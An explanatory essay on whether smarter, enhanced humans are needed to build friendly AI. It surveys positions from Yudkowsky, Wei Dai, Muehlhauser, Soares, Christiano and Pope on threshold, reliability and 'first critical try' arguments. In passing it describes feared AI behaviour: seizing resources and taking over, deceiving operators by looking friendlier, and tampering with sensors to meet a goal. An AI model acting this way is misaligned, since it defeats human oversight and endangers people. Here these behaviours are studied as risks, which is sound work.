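# Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI: Would Smarter Humans Speed Up Safe AI, and Is It Impossible Without Them?

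## What is the claim about intelligence amplification and friendly AI?

Intelligence amplification is any method that makes people, living or not yet born, markedly better at solving problems that depend on thinking. Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that is far more capable than humans and whose goals and behaviour are reliably good for them. Since the 2000s, a fairly small circle of researchers and forum writers has argued about how intelligence amplification would affect the chances of building friendly AI. Some think nobody will build it until there are smarter people to do so. Others hold only that smarter people would build it sooner, or would be more likely to get it right at the first attempt. Either group might summarise its view as "we need smarter humans first", so it is easy to mistake evidence for the weaker claim for evidence for the stronger one.

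### Friendly, unfriendly and general AI

The term "friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he described the design features he thought would make an artificial mind benevolent. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of a book chapter published in 2008, used the term for both the knowledge people would need to choose a powerful AI's goals and the AI they could build with that knowledge. Researchers now mostly call this aim alignment.

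An unfriendly AI is one of similar power whose goals are not reliably good for humans. An AI can be unfriendly even if nobody meant any harm. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) give the example of a machine whose final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. It would have a reason to take the resources that people live on, because it could use them to work on the problem.

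General AI is AI, friendly or not, that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. Some people in this debate mean something stronger. *FAQ Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* describes "actual" AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that probably does not exist yet, has fluid intelligence and a machine's advantages in improving itself, and is likely to take over the world shortly after its creation. Two people can therefore agree about what existing systems can do and still disagree about whether general AI is already here.

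Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, whatever their goals. Alignment research is the technical and philosophical work of making them pursue what people intend and value. Yudkowsky's draft explains that it has to be both because builders can fail technically, when their program does not work the way they think it does, or philosophically, when they set out to build the wrong thing and even success would help nobody.

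It matters whether friendly AI comes first, because an AI as good as its makers at designing AI could improve itself repeatedly. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that it could soon leave humans with no more power to negotiate than chimpanzees have with people. The first powerful AI may therefore settle the outcome, and a friendly AI built later may be unable to change it.

### Ways of making people smarter

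Amplification goes by several names. TsviBT (2026), in *New cause area*, lists "human intelligence enhancement" and "human intelligence augmentation" as equivalents. TsviBT is the pen name of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI and now works on amplification because he thinks it will reduce the danger from AI. The main routes are these:

- Embryo selection: parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose among their embryos by a genetic score for intelligence.
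- Gene editing: biologists change gene variants that go with higher intelligence, in the cells from which a child will grow or in the brain cells of adults.
- Drugs: people take substances meant to improve attention, memory or learning.
- Brain implants: surgeons insert electrodes that connect a brain to a computer, to another brain, or to distant parts of itself.
- Brain emulation: engineers scan a brain, run it as software, and then speed up or improve the software.

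Advocates also use the word "reprogenetics" for biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children, including embryo selection and some gene editing.

How much a method could raise intelligence matters as much as how it works. *FAQ Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* takes up the usual distinction between weak amplification, for which drugs are an obvious candidate, and strong amplification, which would have large effects on intelligence. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT dismisses the drugs people take today, brain training and better sleep as ways to produce the abilities he is after. When he and others say that amplification could change the outcome with AI, they mostly mean the strong kind, which nobody has yet demonstrated in a human.

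### Four claims behind one slogan

"We need smarter humans first" can carry at least four meanings.

The impossibility claim is that unenhanced humans could never build friendly AI, however much time and funding they had, just as chimpanzees could never prove Pythagoras's theorem. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came close to this position in 2012. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces a passage in which he imagines that a team has a formal argument for its AI's friendliness and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. He still puts the chance of a bad outcome above 90%, because he thinks designing a friendly goal is "likely", though not certain, "to be beyond the abilities even of the best team of humans".

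The time-limited claim is that unenhanced humans could not build friendly AI before someone builds unfriendly AI. A question from the end of Yudkowsky's chapter fits this claim well: how was a tenth-century peasant supposed to invent a cure for tuberculosis? The peasant could not, and the patients died. People with much the same brains found streptomycin in the 1940s, so humans were capable of finding a cure, but not in the time the peasant had.

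The two claims have different implications for a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI that lasts long enough for other work to catch up. Suppose governments maintained a halt for two centuries. If only the time-limited claim is true, ordinary researchers might work out how to build friendly AI in that time. If the impossibility claim is true, they would still fail unless someone used the time to produce abler researchers.

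The relative speed-up claim is that amplification would bring friendly AI closer by more years than it would general AI. For example, the claim would hold if general AI were 40 years away and friendly AI 60, and amplification cut those figures to 35 and 45. General AI would still arrive ten years before friendly AI, but a ten-year halt would be enough to close the gap, instead of a twenty-year one. People who accept the claim tend to think that friendly AI is idea-bound, meaning that a lack of good ideas holds it up more than a lack of computing power, money, experiments or labour. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification, X-risk is existential risk), TsviBT (2025) argues more broadly that a greater capacity for difficult new ideas "preferentially increases our ability to get Big Good outcomes" as against big bad ones.

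The reliability claim is that enhanced researchers who think they have a working friendly AI are more likely to be right than unenhanced researchers who think the same. If two engineering firms each declare a hundred bridges safe, and ninety-nine of one firm's bridges stay up but only ninety of the other's, the first firm is more reliable in this sense, regardless of how quickly the firms worked or how many designs they threw away. For AI this difference could be decisive, since a failed first attempt may leave nobody to make a second. Yudkowsky's draft makes the underlying point that people can survive not knowing how to build a friendly AI if they know that they don't know, and that mistaken confidence is what leads to catastrophe.

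The claims are only loosely connected logically. If the impossibility claim is true and someone eventually builds a powerful AI anyway, the time-limited claim is also true, but the time-limited claim does not imply the impossibility claim. The relative speed-up and reliability claims could both be true even if unenhanced researchers would have succeeded without help. All four claims could be true even if amplification arrives too late to help or the enhanced researchers also fail.

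Benson-Tilsen's own statements shift easily between these meanings. *Singularity crisis ahead*, a Genetic Literacy Project press profile, reports that he left MIRI convinced that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that he does not think anybody is today. A newspaper reader would take that for the impossibility claim. In his overview of methods, he writes just as flatly that humans alive now cannot work out how to make an AGI that turns out well, but a couple of paragraphs later he makes the time-limited claim that the problems are beyond the present population "given the available time (some decades)". A year later, in the essay on existential risk, he argued for relative speed-up, and his emphasis on problems that allow only one attempt also comes close to the reliability claim.

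### How the debate began

Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in 2008 in a volume on global catastrophic risks. It already distinguished between friendly AI being impossible for humans and humans failing to solve it in time. Yudkowsky wrote that there were many vaguely plausible reasons why it might be humanly impossible, but he found it "still more likely" that the problem was solvable and that no one would get around to solving it in time. In the more hopeful closing pages, he thought that "mere fallible humans" could succeed. He also expected AI to come before serious amplification, much as it is easier to build a 747 from scratch than to enlarge a bird to that size.

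Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had earlier proposed the digital currency b-money, took the other side in July 2011 in "Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies", a post on Yudkowsky's discussion forum, LessWrong. He suggested investing in ways to produce more geniuses, such as cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay AI until those children had grown up. He argued for this partly because he doubted that the minimum intelligence needed to build unfriendly AI would be enough to build friendly AI. Justin Shovelain had recently shown about two dozen people a document in favour of "IA first" (IA being intelligence amplification), and by Wei Dai's account most of them agreed or nearly agreed. Wei Dai's position also assumed a time limit. When a commenter objected that humanity would surely manage a great deal in 500 years, he answered that the relevant horizon was 100 years at most.

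Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave the question its fullest early treatment in his 2013 post "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI". He assumed that within a couple of centuries the world would probably settle into one of four stable conditions: friendly AI, unfriendly AI, extinction from some other cause, or a global government strong enough to prevent general AI. Amplification was one of several strategies he listed for reaching friendly AI, beside direct technical work and better political institutions. He offered five considerations about it, as quick sketches, and said that he doubted the first:

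1. Friendly AI may be so hard that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build it, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unfriendly AI given a few more decades, much computing power, and trial and error.
2. Amplification would speed up friendly AI relative to general AI if friendly-AI researchers could somehow keep the technology to themselves.
3. Powerful amplification would probably spread widely and accelerate economic growth and science in general, which might help or harm the prospects of friendly AI.
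4. Amplification may improve people's rationality and philosophical ability, so that more of them notice the dangers of AI and act sensibly.
5. Amplification may make the intelligence and understanding of designers count for more in AI development, relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge.

The first item concerns whether friendly AI is impossible, or nearly so, without smarter humans, and several of the others concern relative speed-up. Reliability came up in the comments, where one reader thought Muehlhauser had framed the matter too starkly. The reader proposed comparing two teams that each think they have built a friendly AI, one with IQs of 150 and the other with IQs above 200, by the odds that they are correct.

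Interest has grown since. On LessWrong's *Intelligence amplification* topic page, Wei Dai's post has 52 points from readers' votes, Benson-Tilsen's October 2024 overview has 304, and "How to Make Superbabies", from February 2025, has 646. These numbers are only a rough guide because the forum's readership has changed. Yudkowsky's view has also changed. As TsviBT describes it, he now sees amplification as a main way out of the danger, or the main one, provided that people first delay general AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a companion essay published in January 2026, gives reasons why amplification might make the danger worse.

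### What the IQ figures mean

Muehlhauser's first consideration relies on numbers that are less precise than they appear. Test-makers scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. If scores follow a normal curve even at the extremes, we can calculate how rare any score is. The last column below assumes a world population of eight billion.

| IQ at or above | Standard deviations above average | How rare | Expected number alive |
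|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 170 | 4.7 | 1 in 650,000 | 12,000 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |
| 205 | 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

The bottom of Muehlhauser's range, an IQ of 130, is about the level of the ablest student in an ordinary school class, while the people at the top, 170, would fit in a small stadium. The people in "a large team of IQ 200+ humans" do not exist. Only amplification could produce them, which is why the figure appears in this debate. TsviBT aims slightly higher, at many people seven standard deviations above the average, a level he rounds to about one person in a trillion.

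Tests do not measure reliably that far out. Test-makers set the scale by giving the test to a sample of people and ranking the results. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 45 people above 130 and, very probably, nobody above 160. Scores beyond that point are extrapolated from the curve, and nobody knows whether real ability follows the curve there. The scores of 200 in biographies of child prodigies often come from an older method that divides a child's mental age by actual age, so a six-year-old who performs like a twelve-year-old scores 200. Those scores are not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

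Even a perfect IQ test would only rank people. It would not measure how much more a person at 200 can solve than a person at 160. In his draft, Yudkowsky likens the differences such tests detect to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants", small beside the gap between humans and other animals. TsviBT accepts IQ as a very imperfect but sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability. That seems fair for finding gene variants across large groups of ordinary people, but the proxy is much weaker support for a forecast that a team at IQ 200 would solve a problem on which every team at 160 had failed.

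## Why might unenhanced humans be unable to build friendly AI?

Wei Dai gave the oldest argument for this conclusion, which uses no IQ figures, in his 2011 post. He reasoned that there must be a minimum level of intelligence below which people have a negligible chance of building friendly AI. Humans seem at best barely intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability. It would be surprising if friendly and unfriendly AI required exactly the same minimum, so humans are probably below the minimum for friendly AI.

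Later arguments are less about whether people could ever think of a solution than about whether they could recognise one before risking everything on it.

### Two thresholds

Inventing a given technology plausibly requires some minimum level of intelligence. When a commenter pointed out that knowledge accumulates, so that the species that invented windmills could go on to invent space shuttles, Wei Dai asked whether a slightly less intelligent humanity might have stopped at windmills. He suggested that mechanical intuition and trial and error might be enough for a windmill, but that a space shuttle needs higher mathematics and computers, which people below a certain IQ cannot understand, let alone invent. Nobody can test this, so the example shows only that such a minimum is conceivable.

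Building friendly AI also seems to take at least as much intelligence as building unfriendly AI, since anyone who can build a powerful AI with good goals can build a powerful AI.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that humans are barely smart enough to build unfriendly AI. Suppose, for illustration, that unfriendly AI takes researchers with an IQ of 150 and friendly AI takes researchers with an IQ of 160. If the best available researchers have IQs of 155, they can build only unfriendly AI, but if they have IQs of 175, they can build either. Wei Dai's point about coincidence is a reason to expect some gap between the thresholds, but it doesn't show whether the gap is wider than the margin by which humans clear the lower one. For that he relied on his impression that the margin is tiny. He described the argument as an attempt to put part of an intuition into words, and he thought there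 were no good formal tools for settling the question.

If the threshold argument works as Wei Dai first stated it, it establishes the impossibility claim. He thought the chance of success was low "even if given unlimited financial resources". When questioned, he gave a limit of 100 years, and with that limit the argument supports only the time-limited claim.

Wei Dai also considered the risk that people trying to build friendly AI will build unfriendly AI by accident. He thought it safe to assume that this risk follows an upside-down U as the builders' intelligence increases. Presumably builders of low ability cannot make anything powerful enough to be dangerous, while very able builders can make something powerful and also get its goals right. The risk peaks between them, among people who can build a powerful AI but cannot get its goals right. If present-day researchers are still on the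 rising side of that curve, a small increase in their intelligence would make an accident more likely, and only a large one would make it less likely.

### Why trial and error might favour unfriendly AI

In Muehlhauser's 2013 version, only a large team of researchers with IQs of 200 can build friendly AI, but less able researchers can build unfriendly AI using computing power and trial and error. This version is sharper because it suggests why the two thresholds might be far apart: the less able researchers can get results without understanding them. Companies today train AI systems by adjusting billions of numerical settings until performance improves, and their engineers don't have to know why the trained system works.

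TsviBT gives two reasons why this shortcut might not lead to friendly AI. First, good outcomes usually take more knowledge than bad ones. For example, it is much easier to make a pile of nuclear material that melts down than one that supplies usable energy without melting. Second, people who merely want a powerful AI can learn by trial and error, because a system that is too weak leaves everybody alive. People who want a friendly AI might instead build a powerful system with bad goals, and they could not learn from that failure, so they need to find the answer by thinking.

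If friendly AI takes a large team of people with IQs of 200, the impossibility claim is true. TsviBT's reasons suggest only that friendly AI needs more ideas than unfriendly AI, and he uses them to argue for something like the relative speed-up claim. They would also support the time-limited claim if rival developers are working on general AI in the meantime. But they don't establish the impossibility claim, because even if friendly AI needs many more ideas, ordinary people might be able to produce them in two centuries.

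### Recognising a real solution

Another of Wei Dai's commenters asked for evidence that much smarter researchers would do better, and specifically whether, given that somebody builds general AI, researchers as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would make it at least twice as likely to be friendly. Wei Dai had no such evidence. He replied that if even researchers that able could not attempt friendly AI without unacceptable risk, he would expect them to realise this and look for a less direct route, such as first creating minds more capable than their own. On this view, smarter researchers have an advantage partly because they can better recognise when they have not solved the problem.

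Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, later made this kind of self-knowledge central to their case. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against building superintelligence with anything like present methods. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an answer on the book's website, they write that people are not yet at a level where believing they have solved alignment is good evidence that they have.

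Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of alchemists, who tried for centuries to turn lead into gold. Nuclear physicists can now do this in minute quantities by changing the atoms' nuclei. A physicist's knowledge of how to make gold ought in principle to feel different from an alchemist's sense of great enlightenment, they argue, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares see a related weakness in modern scientists, who grow attached to their theories and give them up only after repeated contrary results, and sometimes not even then. They blame a lack of care and self-awareness in humans, and do not think every possible mind must have the same limit.

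Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that people can do better. He completed general relativity, his theory of gravity, in 1915, decades before engineers could put clocks in orbit and find that they ran at a different rate from clocks on the ground. He had some evidence, such as a small unexplained drift in the orbit of Mercury, but far less than most scientists would have needed. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising or favouring evidence for what they already believed, and correct for it. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they might stop being systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields, so that the ideas they expected to work would work.

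These examples support the argument less than they first seem to. Isaac Newton was one of the most intelligent people in history, and he wrote roughly a million words on alchemy. Einstein spent much of the last thirty years of his life trying and failing to find a unified theory of physics. Even the highest intelligence humans have reached so far does not reliably protect people from false solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people smarter than Einstein, but then Einstein's career is weak evidence that those people would have the self-knowledge they need.

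Self-criticism could matter more than inventiveness, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a team comes up with 100 designs for a friendly AI, of which 5 would work. Its checks pass 90% of the working designs and 20% of the faulty ones. On average, it approves 4.5 working designs and 19 faulty ones, so a design it approves has only a 19% chance of working. A second team is no more inventive, but it passes only 1% of faulty designs. It approves 4.5 working designs and about one faulty one, so 83% of the designs it approves work. If the first team instead became twice as inventive, so that 10 of its 100 designs would work, only 33% of the designs it approved would work.

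The commenter on Muehlhauser's post who wanted to compare two teams by their odds of being correct was asking about these percentages. The comment was an early and unusually clear statement of the reliability claim. The commenter did not accept the impossibility claim, and thought that a group of normal people could probably develop a friendly AI, but that enhanced people were more likely to do so on the first try without missing a vital detail. The commenter also expected enhanced people to have better, though not necessarily good, odds of noticing in time that something had gone wrong, and to be less likely to fail at related tasks, such as keeping control of an AI that only answers questions.

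If the argument from self-knowledge is sound, it establishes the reliability claim, but not that unenhanced people could never find a working design. The first team in the example has five working designs but cannot identify them. Outsiders would have the same problem. If several companies each announced a safe design, regulators without a mature science of artificial minds would have no dependable way to tell which company was right.

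### Why a single attempt matters

A team that is right 19% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Chemists learned which reactions work in roughly this way, by surviving many failures. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humanity usually survives its mistakes, as it survived every alchemist's error, but they think superintelligence is an exception.

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* argues that developers can learn a good deal from experiments on weak systems, but must eventually run a system that would kill everyone if they had got its goals wrong. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". Some problems may not show up before then. His example is a system that deceives its operators by changing its behaviour to look friendlier, which he expected superintelligent systems to do. He reasoned that if this problem is about average in how early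 it appears, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear later than this one.

A theory of AI minds could fit every laboratory result and still fail the first time a system had a real opportunity to take power. Newton's laws passed more than two centuries of tests, and the few signs of trouble, such as the drift in Mercury's orbit, looked minor. Yet engineers who used those laws to steer a probe at close to the speed of light would have missed their target.

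*AGI Ruin* also separates having only one critical try from having limited time. Yudkowsky thinks either restriction alone would put humanity in serious danger, and he believes humanity faces both. Time is limited because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. This argument about time supports the time-limited claim.

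He denies that he is arguing that aligning a superintelligence is impossible. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His analogy comes from activation functions, which determine how strongly an artificial neuron responds to its input. In the early decades of the field, most neural networks used sigmoid functions, which are complicated and fragile. Researchers later found that a much simpler function worked better, one that passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The missing ideas in alignment may be just as simple once found. In that case friendly AI is idea-bound, but the ideas need not be too difficult for ordinary people to understand.

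Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that the problem is impossible for human science if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he also says they will not get the retries. The essay therefore leaves open whether unenhanced researchers could succeed if a halt gave them two centuries but still only one critical try.

### "Back off and augment"

Yudkowsky came closer to answering that question in a LessWrong comment, after another user described him as thinking that people could solve alignment on paper. He replied that he did not expect a solution from theory alone, or from adjusting systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping that their good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He wrote that guessing the answer "even with some safe weak lesser tries is still impossibly hard". He urged humanity to "back off and augment", rather than to back off and find a clever theory.

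Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked how augmented people would solve the problem, if not with a clever theory or by guessing with the help of weak attempts. Yudkowsky replied that "they can solve it however they like" once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes do not. He had some guesses of his own, but said that any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder".

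One participant thought this attitude might harm the small field that studies the theoretical foundations of intelligent agents. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have worked out the basics of quantum mechanics or general relativity themselves, but they did useful work once they had been given the foundations. If alignment is similar, a group that needs hints might still be able to finish the job. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that Yudkowsky had already published more than a million words on how to approach such problems. Asked whether anyone had read them and now understood how Yudkowsky would proceed, the defender said Soares probably had, but conceded that other researchers had taken up Yudkowsky's programme less successfully than he would have predicted ten years earlier.

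We can't tell from that disappointing record how much of the failure was due to a lack of intelligence. The same defender listed other possible explanations, including weak institutional support, the success of engineering approaches that do without theory, flaws in Yudkowsky's own approach, and the lack of any superintelligence to study. Smarter researchers might overcome some of these obstacles.

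Yudkowsky's reply to Kosoy amounts to a demanding form of the reliability claim, in which nobody should attempt friendly AI until their expectations of success are almost always right. He leaves the method to the people who meet this condition. He does not explain how a group would know that it met the condition, and a group that is bad at judging its own solutions may also be bad at judging how reliable its judgement is.

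An observer might find out by testing the group on other problems where it could safely learn whether it was right. The group would need about 300 successes in a row before the observer could be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. The observer would also have to assume that a good record on those problems carries over to designing a superintelligence, which would be a new kind of problem for everyone.

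The words "impossibly hard" make a stronger claim than one about reliability. If Yudkowsky meant them literally, he was claiming that unenhanced humans cannot build friendly AI when they get only one critical try, however long they have to prepare. A short forum comment is weak evidence for such a precise position, and he may have meant only that the chance of success is too small to rely on.

Other commenters objected that he had reinvented the AI companies' plan to hand alignment research over to future AIs, with enhanced humans in their place. Yudkowsky and Soares think the two plans differ because humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people share the basic social motives of everyone else, and a modestly enhanced person would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as other humans. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) disputes this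 advantage, but its argument concerns people with IQs that might reach the 300s, far beyond the one or two steps that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

### How far Yudkowsky and Soares go

Soares had given a different account in 2022 of why humanity was likely to fail. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on what he saw as the central difficulties of alignment. Many people thought his reason was that he considered alignment extraordinarily difficult on a technical level, which he called "flatly false". He regarded it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, and doubted that it was very different from problems humanity had solved before. It was harder because people would probably have to master general intelligence before they had spent much time working with it, but that alone did not make him lose hope. If he was right, the main problem was a lack of attention to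 the central difficulties, and researchers of ordinary ability might have been enough if they had worked on them.

By 2025 he and Yudkowsky gave intelligence a larger role, though they still wrote that alignment did not look "fundamentally unsolvable". The book's website includes a page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, that invites biotechnology researchers, funders and policymakers to get in touch. It describes the problem as "likely solvable in principle" but far beyond what today's researchers can solve on the first critical try, and says smarter humans would "perhaps" have a chance. The page adds that enhanced people who failed to solve alignment might still reduce the danger by designing better treaties, professional rules and other institutions.

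"Solvable in principle" is compatible with the impossibility claim, because a problem can have a solution that no unenhanced person could find. In the longer If Anyone Builds It answer, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a problem can be too hard for even the best human scientists, or too hard to solve within the required time. The first possibility would make the impossibility claim true, and the second only the time-limited claim. They do not say clearly which kind of problem they think alignment is, though they also say that augmentation might make it possible "at all" to solve alignment, which sounds like the impossibility claim.

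They are also cautious about the remedy, calling it "very uncertain" whether the plan would succeed in practice. It would require many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work, so AI development would have to be halted first. They recommend investing in several strategies that do not rely on AI, and say human enhancement currently seems the most promising.

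## Why do others reject the impossibility claim?

Rejecting the impossibility claim only requires thinking that unenhanced researchers would eventually work out how to build friendly AI. Some people who think this also expect those researchers to run out of time. Others regard alignment as a fairly ordinary engineering problem, and if they are right, the time-limited claim is probably false too.

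### Muehlhauser's 50 to 150 years

Muehlhauser doubted that friendly AI would require a team of people with IQs above 200. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work it out in 50 to 150 years if they were trying to solve the right problems and were not in a "death race" with people building unfriendly AI, which he considered a strictly easier task.

If he was right, the impossibility claim is false, but the time-limited claim could still be true, because his second condition removes the time limit. Counting from 2013, his range runs from 2063 to 2163. If somebody builds general AI in 2035, researchers would be 28 years short by his most hopeful estimate and 128 years short by his least hopeful. A long enough halt could give them that time without any amplification.

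The same figure can also be a reason to want smarter people, even though it counts against the impossibility claim. One commenter thought general AI was about a decade away if properly funded, and concluded that if friendly AI needed 50 years or more of theory, MIRI was on the wrong track and ought to consider amplification.

Muehlhauser's figure should be treated as an informed guess by someone who knew the field well. He didn't derive it from anything, list the problems researchers would have to solve, or compare them with problems that took other fields a century. He said that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI disagreed with parts of the post, and that he might change his own mind. He also said that if ordinary smart people failed in that time, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill before a lack of IQ.

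Muehlhauser's figure also leaves open whether "figuring out" friendly AI includes recognizing which theory is correct. A team might write down the correct theory within 150 years and still be unable to tell it from several wrong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that unenhanced people fail at telling them apart.

### Windmills and space shuttles

When a commenter told Wei Dai that knowledge accumulates, he answered that some ideas are out of reach below a certain IQ. The commenter was not persuaded. They expected that a species whose members were all only just clever enough to invent windmills would eventually build space shuttles, though it would take much longer than humans did, provided that it stumbled on some institution for doing science and its civilisation didn't collapse. On this view, people of modest ability can learn science, just as they can learn a language, although they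 take longer and each of them masters less. Societies leave research to very able people because that is efficient, but the others could do it if they had to.

The two sides disagree about whether more time can make up for limited ability. It can if researchers are able to break a hard problem into pieces small enough for ordinary people to learn, but not if the solution requires an idea that one person must understand as a whole and nobody alive can.

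The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic structure, supports both sides. About a hundred mathematicians worked on it over several decades, and the proof runs to many thousands of pages, far more than most specialists will ever read. By pooling their work, they finished something too large for any one of them. But pooling also left them mistaken for two decades about whether they had finished. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but two mathematicians didn't close the remaining gap until 2004, with more than a thousand further pages. Wei Dai could add that every contributor was a professional mathematician, so the example doesn't show that pooling lowers the ability each piece requires.

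Another commenter disputed the premise that humans are barely smart enough to build unfriendly AI. Humanity had developed probability theory in the last 500 years, utility theory (the mathematics of preferences and choices) in the last 100, and a formal theory of causation in the last 50. Even a cautious estimate of one breakthrough per century would mean five more in the next 500 years, and the commenter could not believe that humans would still be barely capable of building unfriendly AI by then. If humans can become more than smart enough to build unfriendly AI, they may also be able to build friendly AI, provided it requires only modestly more intelligence.

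Wei Dai gave this commenter a limit of 100 years because he expected brain emulation or some other form of amplification to arrive within a century even if nobody made a special effort. The commenter agreed that Wei Dai's intuition was much more plausible over 100 years. A third participant preferred 150, in case civilisation suffered a setback or the technologies turned out to be harder than they looked.

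By that reasoning, nobody will ever find out whether unenhanced people would succeed within five centuries, because people will not stay unenhanced that long.

### Learning before the critical try

Accumulation needs feedback, and in his argument about the first critical try, Yudkowsky says people will not get it where it matters. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, replied to *AGI Ruin* at length in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of treating the first claim as if it implied the second.

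Christiano expects a good deal of feedback from building toy systems that go wrong in the ways people fear and from working on theoretical questions. He expects the same from studying what goes on inside trained networks (interpretability), where researchers can work towards standards that nobody yet meets.

Yudkowsky's example of a problem that shows up late was a system that changes its behaviour to look friendlier. Christiano thinks researchers can study this problem in advance too. He grants that a team that fails to solve it will not notice the problems it hides, but he thinks that team would have failed anyway. A team that solves it can go on to study the others. He therefore thinks the fact that it hides other problems makes little difference to the overall chance of success.

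Christiano thinks the bigger problem is institutional. People usually fix a technology because its failures force them to, and companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but doesn't have as large an effect on the scientific one. If so, people today might be able to do the science but still not do it in time. One commenter thought even this was too pessimistic, because many products may depend on solving alignment problems. For example, an electricity company can't use an AI to run its grid if the AI keeps doing unsafe things.

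Christiano also writes that in virtually every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He was discussing ideas proposed by AI systems, but the point would apply to human ideas as well. If he is right, unenhanced people could be poor at inventing solutions and still good at rejecting false ones.

But elsewhere in the same essay, he agrees with Yudkowsky that people often settle deep disagreements about method very slowly, by seeing what works, and that some of the highest-level questions in alignment will need careful reasoning instead. Answers to those questions may be hard to check. Any competent assayer could test an alchemist's gold, but the corresponding test for a superintelligence would require running it.

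Christiano thinks people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. He says it may be very hard, and that people may fail even if it is easy. By his count, a report from his organisation describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the ones in *AGI Ruin*. For example, if engineers define an AI's goal by what its sensors show, the AI can meet the goal by tampering with the sensors.

A commenter who had privately listed disagreements with *AGI Ruin* found that many of them matched Christiano's. In one, the commenter objected that Yudkowsky kept conflating "alignment is hard" with "alignment is impossible to solve within our time limit", and treated approaches that don't obviously work as doomed. Even if alignment were impossible within the time limit and a particular approach were doomed, the impossibility claim would not follow, because it requires every approach to fail however long people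 have.

### Is alignment an ordinary engineering problem?

In 2023, alignment researcher Quintin Pope responded to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky said that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5%, made a more optimistic case.

One of Pope's main targets was Yudkowsky's analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception and like ice cream, which did not exist when their tastes evolved. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that training a mind for one thing may produce a mind that wants another. Pope objects that evolution works on the genome, which sets up how a brain learns but contains almost none of what it learns, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AI, adjusts the numbers that store the system's knowledge and habits. He also thinks ancient and modern people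 are the wrong comparison, because they are two sets of learners who grew up with different experience. The worry about AI concerns a single trained system that moves into new circumstances, and he expects that system to change less.

Pope's advice for the ice-cream problem is to avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this is not simple, because modern training often uses learned reward functions whose exact shape developers don't know. Christiano lists the related difficulty that people who score an AI's answers will make mistakes, which the system will eventually learn. Pope has a good reply to the analogy, but he has not shown that engineers can follow his advice once a system does things they cannot judge.

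Pope also thinks alignment is more forgiving than computer security. A defence that stops 99% of attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. Nobody is hunting for flaws in an AI's values while engineers train it, so he regards a technique that works 99% of the time as close to a full solution.

How reliable alignment must be depends on how many attempts could be fatal. If developers build twenty systems in succession, each with an independent 1% chance of bad goals, the chance that all twenty turn out well is 82%. If the first fifteen are too weak to do lasting harm, developers can correct those failures, and the chance that the last five all turn out well is 95%. Much of the argument about alignment is over how many systems could do lasting harm, and whether each of those would still have a 99% chance of good goals.

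Yudkowsky has misjudged the difficulty of a technical problem at least once. He used generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two networks against each other to produce realistic images, as an example of something too delicate to have worked at the first attempt. Pope points out that their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked within a day. This is only one anecdote, but Yudkowsky chose the example himself.

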